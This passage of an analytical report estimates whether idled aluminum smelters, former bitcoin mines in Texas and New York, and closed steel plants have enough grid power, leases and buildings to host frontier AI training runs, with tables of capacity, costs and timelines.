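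Europe's curtailed smelters are smaller. Alcoa stopped San Ciprián, in northwestern Spain, at the start of 2022 because electricity was so expensive. At its full output of 228,000 tonnes a year, the plant needs 390 to 415 MW, just enough for a frontier training run. Alcoa began restarting it in 2025 but had to pause in April, when a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. It planned to finish the restart by mid-2026, so the plant probably has little idle power left.

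Slovalco, in Slovakia, is more clearly idled, having stopped making new metal in 2022. It could make about 175,000 tonnes a year, which implies a power draw of 300 to 320 MW. A data center drawing that much power could do the work of a 100-day, 300 MW run in about 125 days, if the grid connection is intact and the Slovak grid can spare the power.

In the table, the loads for Mozal and Tomago are reported figures. Al Taweelah's load comes from EGA's electricity contracts, and the others are calculated with the tonnage formula.

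| Site | Load | IT power at PUE 1.3 | Share of a 300 MW run | Share of the 2028 yardstick | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Taweelah, April 2026 | 2,630 MW | 2,020 MW | 673% | 131–262% | Whole smelter stopped by attack |
| Al Taweelah, December 2026 | about 660 MW | 505 MW | 168% | 33–66% | Last quarter under repair |
| Mozal | 950 MW | 730 MW | 244% | 47–95% | Curtailed; for sale |
| Tomago | 950 MW | 730 MW | 244% | 47–95% | Running at end of 2025 |
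| Alba, lines 1–3 | 520–555 MW | 400–430 MW | 133–142% | 26–55% | Curtailed March 2026 |
| San Ciprián | 390–415 MW | 300–320 MW | 100–107% | 20–42% | Restart due to finish in 2026 |
| Grundartangi, one line | 365–390 MW | 280–300 MW | 94–100% | 18–39% | Restart planned for 2026 |
| Slovalco | 300–320 MW | 230–245 MW | 77–82% | 15–32% | Stopped 2022 |

China makes more than half of the world's aluminum, so it may well have more idle smelter capacity than all of these countries combined. The government caps national capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year, and a company that wants to build a new smelter generally has to retire old capacity or buy the right to replace someone else's. Old plants therefore close while total capacity stays about the same.

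There seems to be no public record of an individual idled Chinese smelter that gives its load, its grid connection and who now has the power. Many Chinese smelters were built with their own coal-fired power stations, and a company that moves its smelting to another province may keep the old station running to sell electricity. National tonnage figures don't show whether any of these sites could supply a gigawatt to a data center.

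## Rockdale, Texas: from smelter to bitcoin mine to AI data center

Rockdale, a town in central Texas, has had an aluminum smelter and a bitcoin mine, and now has the beginnings of an AI data center. Riot Platforms, a Colorado bitcoin miner, controls a 700 MW grid connection there, almost 50% larger than TeraWulf's at Hawesville. But under the leases signed so far, no single AI developer will be able to use close to that much power. The largest tenant has leased 191 MW of IT power, and Riot does not plan to deliver any of it until December 2027.

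### From potlines to bitcoin

Alcoa stopped the Rockdale smelter in 2008, closed it for good in 2017 and sold the property in 2021, 13 years after the smelter last produced metal. The same gap at Hawesville was less than four years.

Alcoa gave the smelter's capacity as 267,000 tonnes a year. At 15 to 16 MWh per tonne, that is a load of 457 to 488 MW, about the same as Hawesville's. The bitcoin mine's connection is more than 200 MW larger. Some of the difference could be headroom, but Hawesville's maximum was only slightly above the load calculated from its tonnage. Most of Rockdale's extra capacity must have gone unused by the smelter or been added by a later owner. An estimate of the site's connection from tonnage alone would be about a third too low.

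Riot rented the land under its mine until January 2026, when it bought 200 acres for $96 million, funded by selling 1,080 bitcoin, according to Quartr's *Riot Platforms (RIOT) Status update summary* (2026). The price was about $137,000 per megawatt of connection capacity, against about $630,000 at Hawesville, but Riot already had the connection and was buying only the land. The purchase saved Riot $130 million in future rent. It also removed the risk that Riot's own lease would run out, which matters because Riot hopes to sign tenants for 20 years. Riot also secured easements in case it can expand the site beyond 700 MW.

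The site may not be able to draw 700 MW today. Finviz's *Riot Platforms Pivots To AI, Lands Massive Data Center Deal With AMD* describes a 700 MW grid connection, and Riot calls its power fully approved and energized. The law firm Foley, which represented Riot in the land purchase, describes the site as "capable of expansion up to 700 MW of gross power". Both descriptions could be accurate if the utility is ready to deliver 700 MW but Riot has not installed enough equipment to use all of it. In that case, the mine may never have drawn the full 700 MW.

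### The two leases of 2026

Riot's first AI tenant was Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which designs chips that compete with Nvidia's. In January 2026 AMD leased 25 MW of IT power for ten years, with rights to expand to 200 MW. In April it doubled the lease to 50 MW.

The second lease is nearly four times as large. In August Riot announced that a "leading frontier AI lab" had leased 191 MW of IT power for 20 years. Riot did not name the lab, but Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as Anthropic, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Signs $9.1 Billion, 20-Year Compute Deal With Riot Platforms* (2026).

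The lease runs until June 2048, and the lab can extend it twice by five years. Riot Platforms (2026) set out when it expects to hand over each part of the site:

| Tenant | IT power | Delivery date | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, first lease | 25 MW | January to May 2026 (delivered) | 25 MW |
| AMD, expansion | 10 MW | November 2026 | 35 MW |
| AMD, expansion | 15 MW | May 2027 | 50 MW |
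| Frontier lab, phase one | 96 MW | December 2027 | 146 MW |
| Frontier lab, phase two | 95 MW | June 2028 | 241 MW |

Riot's accounts support the first row. AMD's initial lease should bring in about $311 million over ten years, or $1.24 million per megawatt a year. Riot collected about $7.7 million in base rent from data centers in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 (*Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元*, 2026). At AMD's rate, that is the quarterly rent on 25 MW.

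Riot expects the lab to pay $9.1 billion over the 20 years, an average of $2.38 million per megawatt a year and nearly twice what AMD pays. Anthropic's rent in Kentucky averages $2.37 million per megawatt a year. The similar rents fit Bloomberg's report but are weak evidence for it, because two different labs signing similar leases in the same summer might well have agreed to the same price.

These rents explain why Riot wants to stop using its power for bitcoin. The lab's lease will bring in an average of $455 million a year, almost exactly the annual rate at which mining at all of Riot's sites earned revenue over the first three quarters of 2026. Mining also loses money once depreciation is included. On that basis, Riot spent about $78,800 per bitcoin in the third quarter, 11% more than the coins were worth when it mined them. Finviz reports that Riot plans to eventually turn over all of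 Rockdale's power to data center tenants.

### Where the 700 MW goes

Riot's leases are in IT power and its connection is in gross power. The table converts between them at three values of PUE:

| | PUE 1.2 | PUE 1.3 | PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power the whole connection could support | 583 MW | 538 MW | 500 MW |
| IT power leased | 241 MW | 241 MW | 241 MW |
| IT power still available to lease | 342 MW | 297 MW | 259 MW |
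| Gross power the two tenants need | 289 MW | 313 MW | 337 MW |
| Gross power left over | 411 MW | 387 MW | 363 MW |

So Riot has leased a little under half of what the site could support. 品傳媒 reports that Riot had leased 1,151 MW in total as of November, including 910 MW at its Corsicana campus. That leaves 241 MW at Rockdale, the same as in August.

By late 2026, Riot had delivered 25 MW of IT power to AMD, or 35 MW if the November phase arrived on time. At a PUE of 1.3, AMD would need at most 33 to 46 MW, about 5 to 7% of the site's 700 MW connection. The frontier lab has received no power yet, so this was the most that any AI user could draw at Rockdale this autumn.

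Riot could still use the remaining 650 to 670 MW for bitcoin. It was still mining in Texas and Kentucky in August, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Platforms Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026), but how much of that load is at Rockdale is uncertain. Riot's electricity bill allows a rough estimate. The company spent $73.5 million on power for mining in the second quarter, which would buy an average of about 840 MW across all its mines at $40 per MWh, or about 560 MW at $60. At either price, Rockdale could have been mining with most of its connection, but the estimate doesn't show that it was.

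As the AI buildings open, the mine will have to fit into what they leave. At a PUE of 1.3:

| Date | IT power delivered to AI tenants | Gross power they need | Left for mining or new tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 25–35 MW | 33–46 MW | 654–668 MW |
| May 2027 | 50 MW | 65 MW | 635 MW |
| December 2027 | 146 MW | 190 MW | 510 MW |
| June 2028 | 241 MW | 313 MW | 387 MW |

Riot can shut down its mining machines in stages to make room for data center buildings, whereas a smelter owner could shut down only a whole potline at a time. Delays also cost Riot little, because the machines can keep mining until a late building is ready.

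The unleased capacity depends on whether AMD uses its expansion rights. If AMD took its full 200 MW, the two tenants would have 391 MW between them, leaving about 147 MW for anyone else.

### What a mining building lacks

A bitcoin mine already has transformers, switchgear and rows of computers that run day and night. It lacks other things that AI training needs because its machines depend little on one another.

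The first gap is in the network. Each mining machine guesses independently, so it needs only a low-bandwidth connection to receive new puzzles and report a correct answer. In a training run, thousands of chips split a single calculation and must constantly exchange results, so a slow link can hold up the whole cluster. If the lab filled its 191 MW with GB200 racks at 140 kW each, it would have about 1,360 racks and 98,000 chips to wire together. Rockdale has fiber access to connect the campus to the outside world, but the network between the chips has to be built from scratch.

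Riot already cools miners by submerging them in tanks of fluid that does not conduct electricity. AI racks are also usually cooled with liquid, but it runs through pipes to metal plates on top of the chips. A converted building might keep some of the equipment that releases heat outdoors, but it would need new pipes, pumps and controls, and floors that can hold much heavier racks.

The largest difference may be in backup power. According to Riot Platforms' *Form 8-K* (2026), Riot buys electricity under fixed-price contracts and earns credits from ERCOT's programs when it pauses its miners. The credits came to $24.7 million in the third quarter, about a fifth of its mining revenue. A mine that earns money by pausing has little reason to buy batteries or diesel generators.

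An AI tenant wants the reverse. The lab's building will be a Tier 3 data center, an industry rating that means staff can take any part of the power or cooling system out of service without shutting down the computers. This requires duplicate equipment throughout and batteries to carry the load until generators start.

Riot announced AMD's lease on January 16, and AMD was operating at Rockdale before the end of the month, so its first space must have been in an existing building. The lab, the larger tenant, is taking over the mine's electricity but not its buildings. Riot is building a new data center to the lab's design. Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, told investors that the company had already cleared and graded the land and would use power already in place, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Riot Platforms Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

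### What the conversion costs

The two approaches have very different prices:

| Work | Riot's cost per MW of IT power | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, first 25 MW | $3.6 million | $90 million |
| AMD, second 25 MW | $3.3 million | $83 million |
| Frontier lab, 191 MW | $11–12 million | $2.1–2.3 billion |

Riot expected to save money on AMD's second 25 MW because it had prepared the building during the first phase, according to MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

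The AMD figures understate the cost of conversion because AMD pays for some of the work itself. Riot reported $32.2 million in the first quarter and $18.3 million in the second for fitting out space for its tenant. If that work was all for the first 25 MW and Riot did not include it in its own construction cost, it adds about $2 million per megawatt and brings the full cost to about $5.6 million per megawatt, still only half that of the lab's new building.

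The lab's building costs slightly more than outsiders expected. In June, before the lease, Loadline's analysis of the Rockdale site, *Derate #001* (2026), estimated liquid-cooled construction at $9–11 million per megawatt of IT power. TeraWulf estimated $9.5–10 million for Hawesville. Neither Riot's figure nor TeraWulf's includes the tenant's servers.

At these prices, money could limit Rockdale's expansion before electricity does. Building the other 297 MW of IT power to the lab's standard would cost $3.3–3.6 billion. Riot had about $950 million in cash and bitcoin at the end of September, and it must also pay for part of Corsicana. Its $573 million interim loan for the lab's building would cover only about a quarter of that project. Riot can borrow more against a signed lease, so it will probably build the rest only once it has a tenant.

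New construction also faces a political risk that an existing mine doesn't. *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease* (Moadel, 2026) lists a possible Texas moratorium on data centers among the threats to Riot's building schedule, which runs through 2028.

### Could Rockdale host a leading run?

The answer depends on how much of the site one developer gets. The table uses a PUE of 1.3 for the whole connection.

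| Part of the site | IT power | Share of a 300 MW run | Share of the largest site, about 1,000 MW | Share of the 2028 yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole connection | 538 MW | 179% | 54% | 35–70% |
| Both tenants | 241 MW | 80% | 24% | 16–31% |
| Frontier lab | 191 MW | 64% | 19% | 12–25% |
| Frontier lab, phase one | 96 MW | 32% | 10% | 6–12% |
| AMD in late 2026 | 25–35 MW | 8–12% | 3–4% | 2–5% |

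No developer at Rockdale has all 700 MW and finished buildings. One that did could easily power a current leading run, even at 500 MW, the top of the plausible range. The developer with the largest share will have 191 MW, so a run that takes 100 days at 300 MW would take about 157 days there. That is well within the 8.6-month limit, so a lab willing to wait could do it.

The wait would be shorter in practice, because the chips will be newer. At the efficiency projected for chips two years newer than Abilene's, 191 MW would support about 400,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, they could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is about twice the compute in the LessWrong commenter's example of a 2026 frontier model, which the first 96 MW alone could match.

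But frontier training runs will have grown by then. In 100 days, the lab's share of Rockdale could perform only 10 to 15% of the computing projected for the largest runs of January 2028. A run that needs 770 MW for 150 days, the low end of the 2028 forecast, would take about 600 days on 191 MW.

If the lab leased everything at Rockdale that AMD has not already leased, it would have about 488 MW of IT power, and the same 2028 run would take about 237 days, just inside the limit. Riot would have to stop mining there altogether, and AMD would have to give up its remaining expansion rights. If AMD used those rights, the lab could get at most 338 MW, and the run would take more than 11 months.

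A building that Riot started now might not open until late 2028. By the start of 2029, even the bigger lease's 488 MW would be only a tenth to a third of the IT power that EPRI's growth rates imply for the largest training run.

The lab also has little reason to fit its largest training run into Rockdale. According to 品傳媒, the same lab leased all 910 MW of IT power at Corsicana from the same landlord, nearly five times as much as at Rockdale.

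## Large bitcoin campuses: Denton, Lake Mariner, Helios, Corsicana and Sweetwater

Three sites in Texas each have about a gigawatt of power or more, according to their owners. Riot owns Corsicana, the crypto finance company Galaxy owns Helios, and the bitcoin miner IREN owns Sweetwater. On paper, each site's connection is at least twice as large as Hawesville's, but most of that power has never run a bitcoin mine or a data center.

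Two smaller campuses are much further along. At Denton, also in Texas, an AI data center has already replaced a bitcoin mine. With its current chips, it would have been the largest AI data center in the world in the spring of 2025. Lake Mariner, in New York, should overtake Denton around the end of this year.

### Denton: a finished conversion

Core Scientific, which owns the Denton site, began as a bitcoin miner and is giving up mining altogether by the end of 2026, as Chowdhary (2026), in *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*, reports. Its tenant at Denton is CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing on Nvidia chips. CoreWeave has contracted for 260 MW of IT power there and probably uses it to serve OpenAI. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) dates each step of the conversion:

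| Date | IT power in use for AI |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Work begins |
| May 2025 | 8 MW |
| December 2025 | 67 MW |
| March 2026 | 131 MW |
| July 2026 | 262 MW |
| May 2027 (planned) | 282 MW |

The whole job took 20 months, about as long as building a large data center from nothing. Core Scientific converted its mining buildings and put up new ones around them. The last step in the table is a $110 million refit of one more existing building, or about $5.5 million per megawatt. That is almost the same as Riot and AMD's combined spending per megawatt at Rockdale and about half the price of new construction.

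The December figure shows that energized power can exceed useful power. Half the campus was energized by then, which would be about 130 MW, but CoreWeave was paying for only 67 MW.

At a PUE of 1.3, 262 MW of IT power needs about 340 MW from the grid. CoreWeave's Denton data center will use as much power as the rest of the city and take up all the spare capacity on its transmission lines, according to Energy Central's digest of a Bloomberg report. The city is building new infrastructure and charging CoreWeave for it. So the mine's old connection was apparently not enough, and there is little room to expand beyond the 282 MW.

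Epoch AI estimates that the Denton campus holds Nvidia B200 chips equivalent to 253,000 H100s, or 970 per megawatt. Its estimate for Helios assumes the same chip but works out to about 1,210 per megawatt. At that ratio, Denton's total could be as high as 317,000.

Denton is slightly too small for a 300 MW run at full speed. It would need about 115 days to do what a 300 MW site with the same chips does in 100. But at 40% utilization and 8-bit precision, its 253,000 H100-equivalents can perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the estimate for training Grok 4. At that rate, Denton could finish the LessWrong commenter's example of a 2026 frontier model in about 75 days.

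The two answers differ because the 300 MW yardstick allows for older chips and for runs larger than the commenter's. Even at 500 MW, the top of the plausible range, a run would take about 190 days at Denton, well within the 8.6-month limit. A former bitcoin mine can therefore host a leading training run today. It is less clear whether anyone would choose to do this, because OpenAI also has Abilene, which has four times as much computing capacity.

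### Lake Mariner: a coal plant, then a mine

Lake Mariner is on the shore of Lake Ontario, at the site of a retired coal-fired power station. TeraWulf, which also owns Hawesville, mined bitcoin there with power drawn from two 345-kilovolt lines that once carried the station's output. In September 2025 it had 245 MW of mining capacity energized, according to Zacks.

TeraWulf has since moved most of its business there from mining to leasing. Its mining revenue fell from $47.6 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $12.8 million a year later, according to TeraWulf (2026). It has leased 438 MW of IT power in all:

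| Part of the campus | IT power | Likely user | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older buildings | about 60 MW | G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi | Running |
| CB-3 | about 42 MW | Anthropic | Running since mid-2026 |
| CB-4 | 168 MW | Anthropic | Due by the end of 2026 |
| CB-5 | 168 MW | Anthropic | Due by the end of March 2027 |

Anthropic's computers are in three new buildings that Fluidstack leases, and they probably use Google's AI chips (TPUs). *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that tenant equipment was energized in two of CB-4's four halls in early November.

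The schedule has slipped by about a quarter. In February, TeraWulf expected to energize CB-4 by the third quarter and CB-5 by the fourth. In *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026), Epoch AI judged the CB-5 date optimistic, based on how long CB-4 and other projects had taken. TeraWulf's current date for CB-5 matches Epoch AI's forecast.

The campus's gross power is less clear. TeraWulf expects the site to support up to 750 MW eventually and is seeking 250 MW of new capacity, which still needs approval. If that 250 MW is the last part of the 750 MW, the site has about 500 MW now. But 438 MW of IT power would need about 570 MW at a PUE of 1.3, so either the campus already has more than 500 MW or TeraWulf expects to use unusually little power for cooling. New York's pause on permits for large data centers may delay the extra 250 MW.

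Epoch AI has revised its estimates of Lake Mariner's computing capacity several times. In June it projected about 270,000 H100-equivalents at the end of October and 470,000 in March 2027. In July, its *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) projected 1,046,000 for the finished campus. The August revision, which covers only the Fluidstack buildings, cut this to 527,000 on 378 MW. Most of the cut comes from assuming about half as much computing per megawatt in the buildings still to come, and little of it from leaving out G42.

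The figure of 270,000 H100-equivalents still looks about right for the whole campus in late 2026. With CB-3 and half of CB-4 running, Anthropic would have about 175,000. G42's share would add about 70,000, for a total near 250,000. Completing CB-4 would raise the total to about 360,000.

Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and has probably grown since. Epoch AI's ranking, updated on November 6, still listed it at 946 MW, but its main data center page lists 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. If the main page is right, Denton and Lake Mariner each have about a sixth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site. The largest site's power figure used for comparison would also rise from about 1,000 MW to about 1,250 MW.

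Once CB-4 is complete, Anthropic will have 210 MW of IT power at Lake Mariner, enough to finish a 300 MW run in about 143 days. CB-5 will raise that to 378 MW, enough to finish the run in about 80 days. Its 527,000 H100-equivalents could perform 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, seven times the estimate for Grok 4.

But at EPRI's growth rates, the power needed for a leading run would rise from 300 MW in December 2026 to between 390 and 430 MW by the end of March 2027. Lake Mariner would therefore be slightly smaller than a leading run when it fully opens, and would fall further behind each month.

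### Helios: 1,630 MW approved, 133 MW delivered

Galaxy bought Helios, in rural West Texas, from the miner Argo Blockchain in December 2022 for about $65 million (Harper 2026, *ERCOT approves 830 MW expansion at Galaxy's Helios site*). The mine used roughly 200 MW at most. Galaxy has since won approval for 1,630 MW, which brings the purchase price to about $40,000 per approved megawatt. TeraWulf paid more than 15 times as much per megawatt for Hawesville.

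ERCOT approved just over half of the 1,630 MW in January 2026, after a study of grid capacity. Harper describes the total as "approved and connected", but by the middle of the year Galaxy had delivered only about 200 MW of gross power to its one tenant, CoreWeave. That provides 133 MW of IT power, according to The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Digital Completes Phase I of Helios Data Center*.

CoreWeave has leased much more than it has received:

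| Phase | IT power | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|
| I | 133 MW | Delivered in the first half of 2026 |
| II | 260 MW | During 2027 |
| III | 133 MW | From 2028 |
| Total | 526 MW | |

According to Galaxy, the 526 MW of IT power takes up 800 MW of gross power, a ratio of 1.52 and the highest of any site so far. West Texas summers may account for part of this, and Galaxy may also be keeping a large reserve. Reports of the deal sometimes confuse the two figures, and Harper's gives 800 MW as the IT load. All 1,630 MW would support about 1,070 MW of IT power at the same ratio, or 1,250 MW at a PUE of 1.3.

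The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Digital Reports $85 Million Q2 2026 Net Loss* reports that CoreWeave's rent will average over $1.2 billion a year. That is about $2.3 million per megawatt of IT power, close to what Anthropic will pay at Hawesville. Evidently, a tenant will pay about as much for a megawatt in a remote part of Texas as for one beside the Ohio River.

In *Coreweave Helios* (2026), Epoch AI expected the first building to be fully running by the end of August, about two months after Galaxy was due to hand it over, because CoreWeave still had to install its chips. The building would then hold chips equivalent to about 160,000 H100s. Epoch AI projects 396 MW of IT power in January 2028 and 528 MW a year later. It lists OpenAI as a possible user but calls this speculative.

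State records support the 2028 date. One registration, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), covers a $900 million building called Helios 2, due to be finished in February 2027. A second registration with the department covers the $1.3 billion Helios 4, due in November 2027. Both are new buildings, so the finished campus will keep little of the old mine except its grid connection.

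The other 830 MW has no announced tenant. If Galaxy found one now and needed two years to build, the second half of Helios would open around the start of 2029. Galaxy also hopes to expand the campus to 3.6 GW, but it has no approval for the last 2 GW or so. Epoch AI doesn't expect any of the capacity still under study to come online before 2029.

At its present size, Helios could just about host a current leading run. A 300 MW run would take about 225 days on its 133 MW.

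### Corsicana: a gigawatt with one tenant

Riot has 1.7 GW of "fully approved" power across its two Texas sites, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center*. Rockdale accounts for 700 MW, which leaves 1,000 MW for Corsicana.

Less than half of that capacity has ever powered a mine. Riot switched on a first phase of about 400 MW in 2024. It planned to add another 600 MW for mining but halted the expansion in early 2025 to look for AI tenants. No industrial user gave up the 600 MW, because Riot had secured it for a mine it did not build.

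This autumn Riot's largest tenant at Rockdale, an unnamed lab, leased 910 MW of IT power at Corsicana for 15 years. The lease is worth about $28 billion, or $2.05 million per megawatt a year, somewhat less than the lab pays at Rockdale. Riot has an energized grid connection, but none of the 910 MW is available to the lab yet, and construction is scheduled to run through 2028.

The lease is surprisingly large for the site. Fitting 910 MW of IT power into 1,000 MW of gross power requires a ratio of 1.10, lower than at any other site here and close to Google's annual average. That would be hard to sustain through a Texas summer. Three values of PUE give quite different requirements:

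| Peak PUE | Gross power needed for 910 MW | IT power from 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,000 MW | 910 MW |
| 1.2 | 1,090 MW | 830 MW |
| 1.3 | 1,180 MW | 770 MW |

Riot may have secured more power since January, or it may plan to generate some on site. If neither is true, the lab may have to run fewer chips in hot weather.

Even 770 MW would be far more than any single AI developer has been promised at another converted mine. The site is about 100 miles from Rockdale, where the same lab will have 191 MW. The two leases total about 1,100 MW of IT power, so the lab might eventually try to train one model across both sites.

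### Sweetwater: never a mine

Sweetwater is the largest of the three sites by planned capacity. In 2025 IREN said it had secured 2,000 MW for the site, divided between two substations. It planned to energize the first, with 1,400 MW, in April 2026 and the second, with 600 MW, in late 2027.

IREN developed Sweetwater from empty land and did its mining elsewhere, mainly at Childress in northern Texas. Its first very large AI contract, signed with Microsoft in November 2025, was also for Childress. Sweetwater is therefore a new site owned by a bitcoin company, and its power was never idle in the way Hawesville's was.

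If IREN met the April date, Sweetwater's substation has since had more energized power than Helios, Denton and Lake Mariner together have put to use. But an energized substation only lets construction crews and machines start drawing power. A developer that began building there in April might not finish until spring 2028. At a PUE of 1.3, the first substation would support about 1,080 MW of IT power and both together about 1,540 MW, which matches the top of the forecast for the largest training run of 2028.

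### Why approved megawatts overstate a site

Helios, Corsicana and Sweetwater have 4,630 MW between them, according to their owners. Bitcoin mines have used about 600 MW of that, or an eighth. The rest would be new demand on the grid, and most of it faces the same obstacles as any other new data center.

Approval to connect to the grid often comes with a timetable. Core Scientific says its site in Hunt County, Texas, which should support about 430 MW, has "an approved ERCOT interconnection ramp schedule", so the load can rise only in steps. The company is also delivering capacity to CoreWeave in stages. By March 2026 it had energized about 350 MW of the 590 MW it owes across several sites, and it expected to deliver the rest by early 2027.

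Some power also depends on equipment that nobody has built. TeraWulf has contracts with the local utility for up to 1 GW at its Muskie site in eastern Kentucky, but none of that power is available today. The first 500 MW should start to arrive in late 2028. Griffin reports that the second 500 MW needs new generation, and the utility's proposed 760 MW gas plant, which state regulators have not yet approved, is not due until 2031. TeraWulf hopes to get some of the second 500 MW in 2029.

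After the grid is ready, the owner still has to find a tenant, borrow money and put up buildings, and the tenant has to install chips. Helios has gone furthest of the three:

| Stage at Helios, late 2026 | Gross power | Share of approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,630 MW | 100% |
| Leased | 800 MW | 49% |
| Delivered to the tenant | about 200 MW | 12% |

In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators and rates their reliability, tracked 377 proposals for campuses of more than 100 MW, all announced since 2021. It expects developers to build half of these campuses, and expects half of those built to reach their planned power. Its general estimate is therefore that 25% of the planned power will be in active use.

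That multiplication is probably a little too pessimistic, because it counts a campus that falls short of its plan as using no power. If such campuses reached half their planned power on average, the total would be about 38%. The record so far still supports the general point. Of the 2021–2024 proposals, 51% were canceled, stalled, delayed or uncertain when the institute checked, and only 12% had an early phase running.

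A quarter of 4,630 MW is about 1,160 MW. The three Texas sites should exceed that, because a typical proposal in the institute's data is less advanced than a project with an approved connection and a signed lease. The leases at Helios and Corsicana alone cover about 1,800 MW of gross power. Uptime's figure is still a useful reason for caution about capacity without a tenant, such as the second half of Helios.

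### Power that the grid can take back

Bitcoin miners such as Riot can earn credits by switching off when the grid is short of power, but stopping costs an AI data center far more. Epoch AI estimates that the Denton campus and its chips cost $9.9 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $226,000 an hour, or $660 for each megawatt-hour the site would have drawn from the grid. Both figures are slightly too high, because the buildings will outlast the chips.

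Riot's accounts show quarterly mining revenue of about 1.7 times its electricity spending. If it pays $40 to $60 per megawatt-hour, it gives up roughly $70 to $100 of revenue for each megawatt-hour it doesn't use. A payment that persuades a miner to switch off would have to be about seven to ten times larger to interest an AI developer.

The cost in time depends on how often the power goes off. Suppose that the operator gets enough warning to save the model's state before each cut and needs an hour to restart afterwards. For a 100-day run at Denton:

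| Interruptions | Time lost | Cost of idle equipment |
|---|---|---|
| One four-hour cut | 5 hours | $1.1 million |
| A four-hour cut every week | 2.9 days | $16 million |
| A four-hour cut every weekday | 14.8 days | $80 million |
| One four-day emergency | 4 days | $22 million |

A power cut without warning would also destroy any work done since the last save, but that is usually a small loss. Large runs stop often anyway, so developers already have software that saves and restarts them automatically. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, most of them caused by faulty hardware.

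Occasional interruptions therefore don't rule out a site. A weekly cut would lengthen the run by about 3%, which a developer might well accept to open a campus six months earlier. Daily cuts would be much harder to accept, and they would come mostly in the hottest and coldest weeks of the year, so a run could lose a lot of time in a single month.

A partial cut in power is harder to handle for a training run than for a bitcoin mine. A miner who has to reduce the load by a fifth can switch off a fifth of the machines. The chips in a training run depend on one another, so the operator would need to slow them all together or restart the run on fewer of them.

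Backup generators can solve the problem if the cuts are short. Satellite images show a row of them beside CB-4 at Lake Mariner and pads for more at Helios. With enough generators, a data center can leave the grid for a few hours without stopping its computers, and it could earn some of the credits that miners do. But the generators add to the cost, and the operator has to keep them fueled if an emergency lasts for days.

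A contract for firm power does not remove the risk of losing power in Texas. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, utilities must be able to cut off new customers of 75 MW or more when a power shortage forces them to cut off other customers too. According to Energy Central, ERCOT warned in July 2025 that demand could exceed the state's dependable supply as early as 2026, with data centers the largest source of growth.

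### Which campuses could host a leading run

The table gives the IT power available to the largest AI user at each site. Capacity with no tenant is counted as if one developer will take all of it.

| Site and date | IT power | Share of a 300 MW run | Share of the largest site, about 1,000 MW | Share of the 2028 yardstick | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, now | 262 MW | 87% | 26% | 17–34% | Running |
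| Lake Mariner, end of 2026 | 210 MW | 70% | 21% | 14–27% | Partly running |
| Lake Mariner, March 2027 | 378 MW | 126% | 38% | 25–49% | Under construction |
| Helios, now | 133 MW | 44% | 13% | 9–17% | Running |
| Helios, January 2028 | 396 MW | 132% | 40% | 26–51% | Under construction |
| Helios, January 2029 | 526 MW | 175% | 53% | 34–68% | Leased |
| Helios, all approved power | 1,070 MW | 357% | 107% | 69–139% | Half has no announced tenant |
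| Corsicana, full lease | 910 MW | 303% | 91% | 59–118% | Leased |
| Sweetwater, first substation | 1,080 MW | 360% | 108% | 70–140% | Planned for April 2026 |
| Sweetwater, both substations | 1,540 MW | 513% | 154% | 100–200% | Planned for late 2027 |

Of the five campuses, only Denton has operated at close to the scale of a current leading training run. Lake Mariner should reach that scale by spring. Every row above the low end of the 2028 forecast describes capacity that nobody can use for computing yet, or that depends on IREN having found a tenant and built quickly.

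Neither Lake Mariner nor Helios can make up for its limited power by training for longer. A 2028 run that needs 770 MW for 150 days would take about 290 days on the 396 MW that Helios should have in January, and over 300 days at Lake Mariner. Either run would be so long that a developer would do better to wait for newer chips.

Corsicana has the best chance, because one lab has already leased enough power there. With all 910 MW, the campus could finish the same run in about 127 days. A run at the top of the forecast, 1,540 MW, would take 254 days, just inside the limit.

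The lab would need the whole campus early in 2028 to do either in time, but Riot may not finish it until the end of that year. By then, EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run will need at least 1,460 MW of IT power. If such a run normally lasts about 170 days, it would take nine months at Corsicana, which is slightly too long to be worth doing. A construction delay of about a year would therefore mean that the largest lease at any former mine, which could plausibly have hosted a leading run, would be suitable only for smaller ones.

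## Closed electric-arc steel plants

A closed electric-arc steel plant usually has a much smaller grid connection than Hawesville or the big Texas bitcoin mines, even though an arc furnace is one of the most powerful single machines on any grid. Figures for individual closed plants are scarce because steelmakers publish their tonnages and furnace sizes but seldom their connection capacities. The best-documented plant, at Newport in Wales, once had a 150 MVA connection, less than a third of Hawesville's capacity.

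### Melting in batches

Steelworkers melt scrap in batches that usually take less than an hour. A crane drops scrap into the furnace, the crew lowers the electrodes and the arc starts. At first the arc burns near the top of the pile, close to the furnace roof, so the operator keeps the power low. Once the electrodes have bored into the scrap, the pile shields the furnace walls and the operator can run a long arc at full power. Refining the liquid steel takes less power. The crew then switches off the arc to pour the steel and refill the furnace, and its power demand drops to almost nothing.

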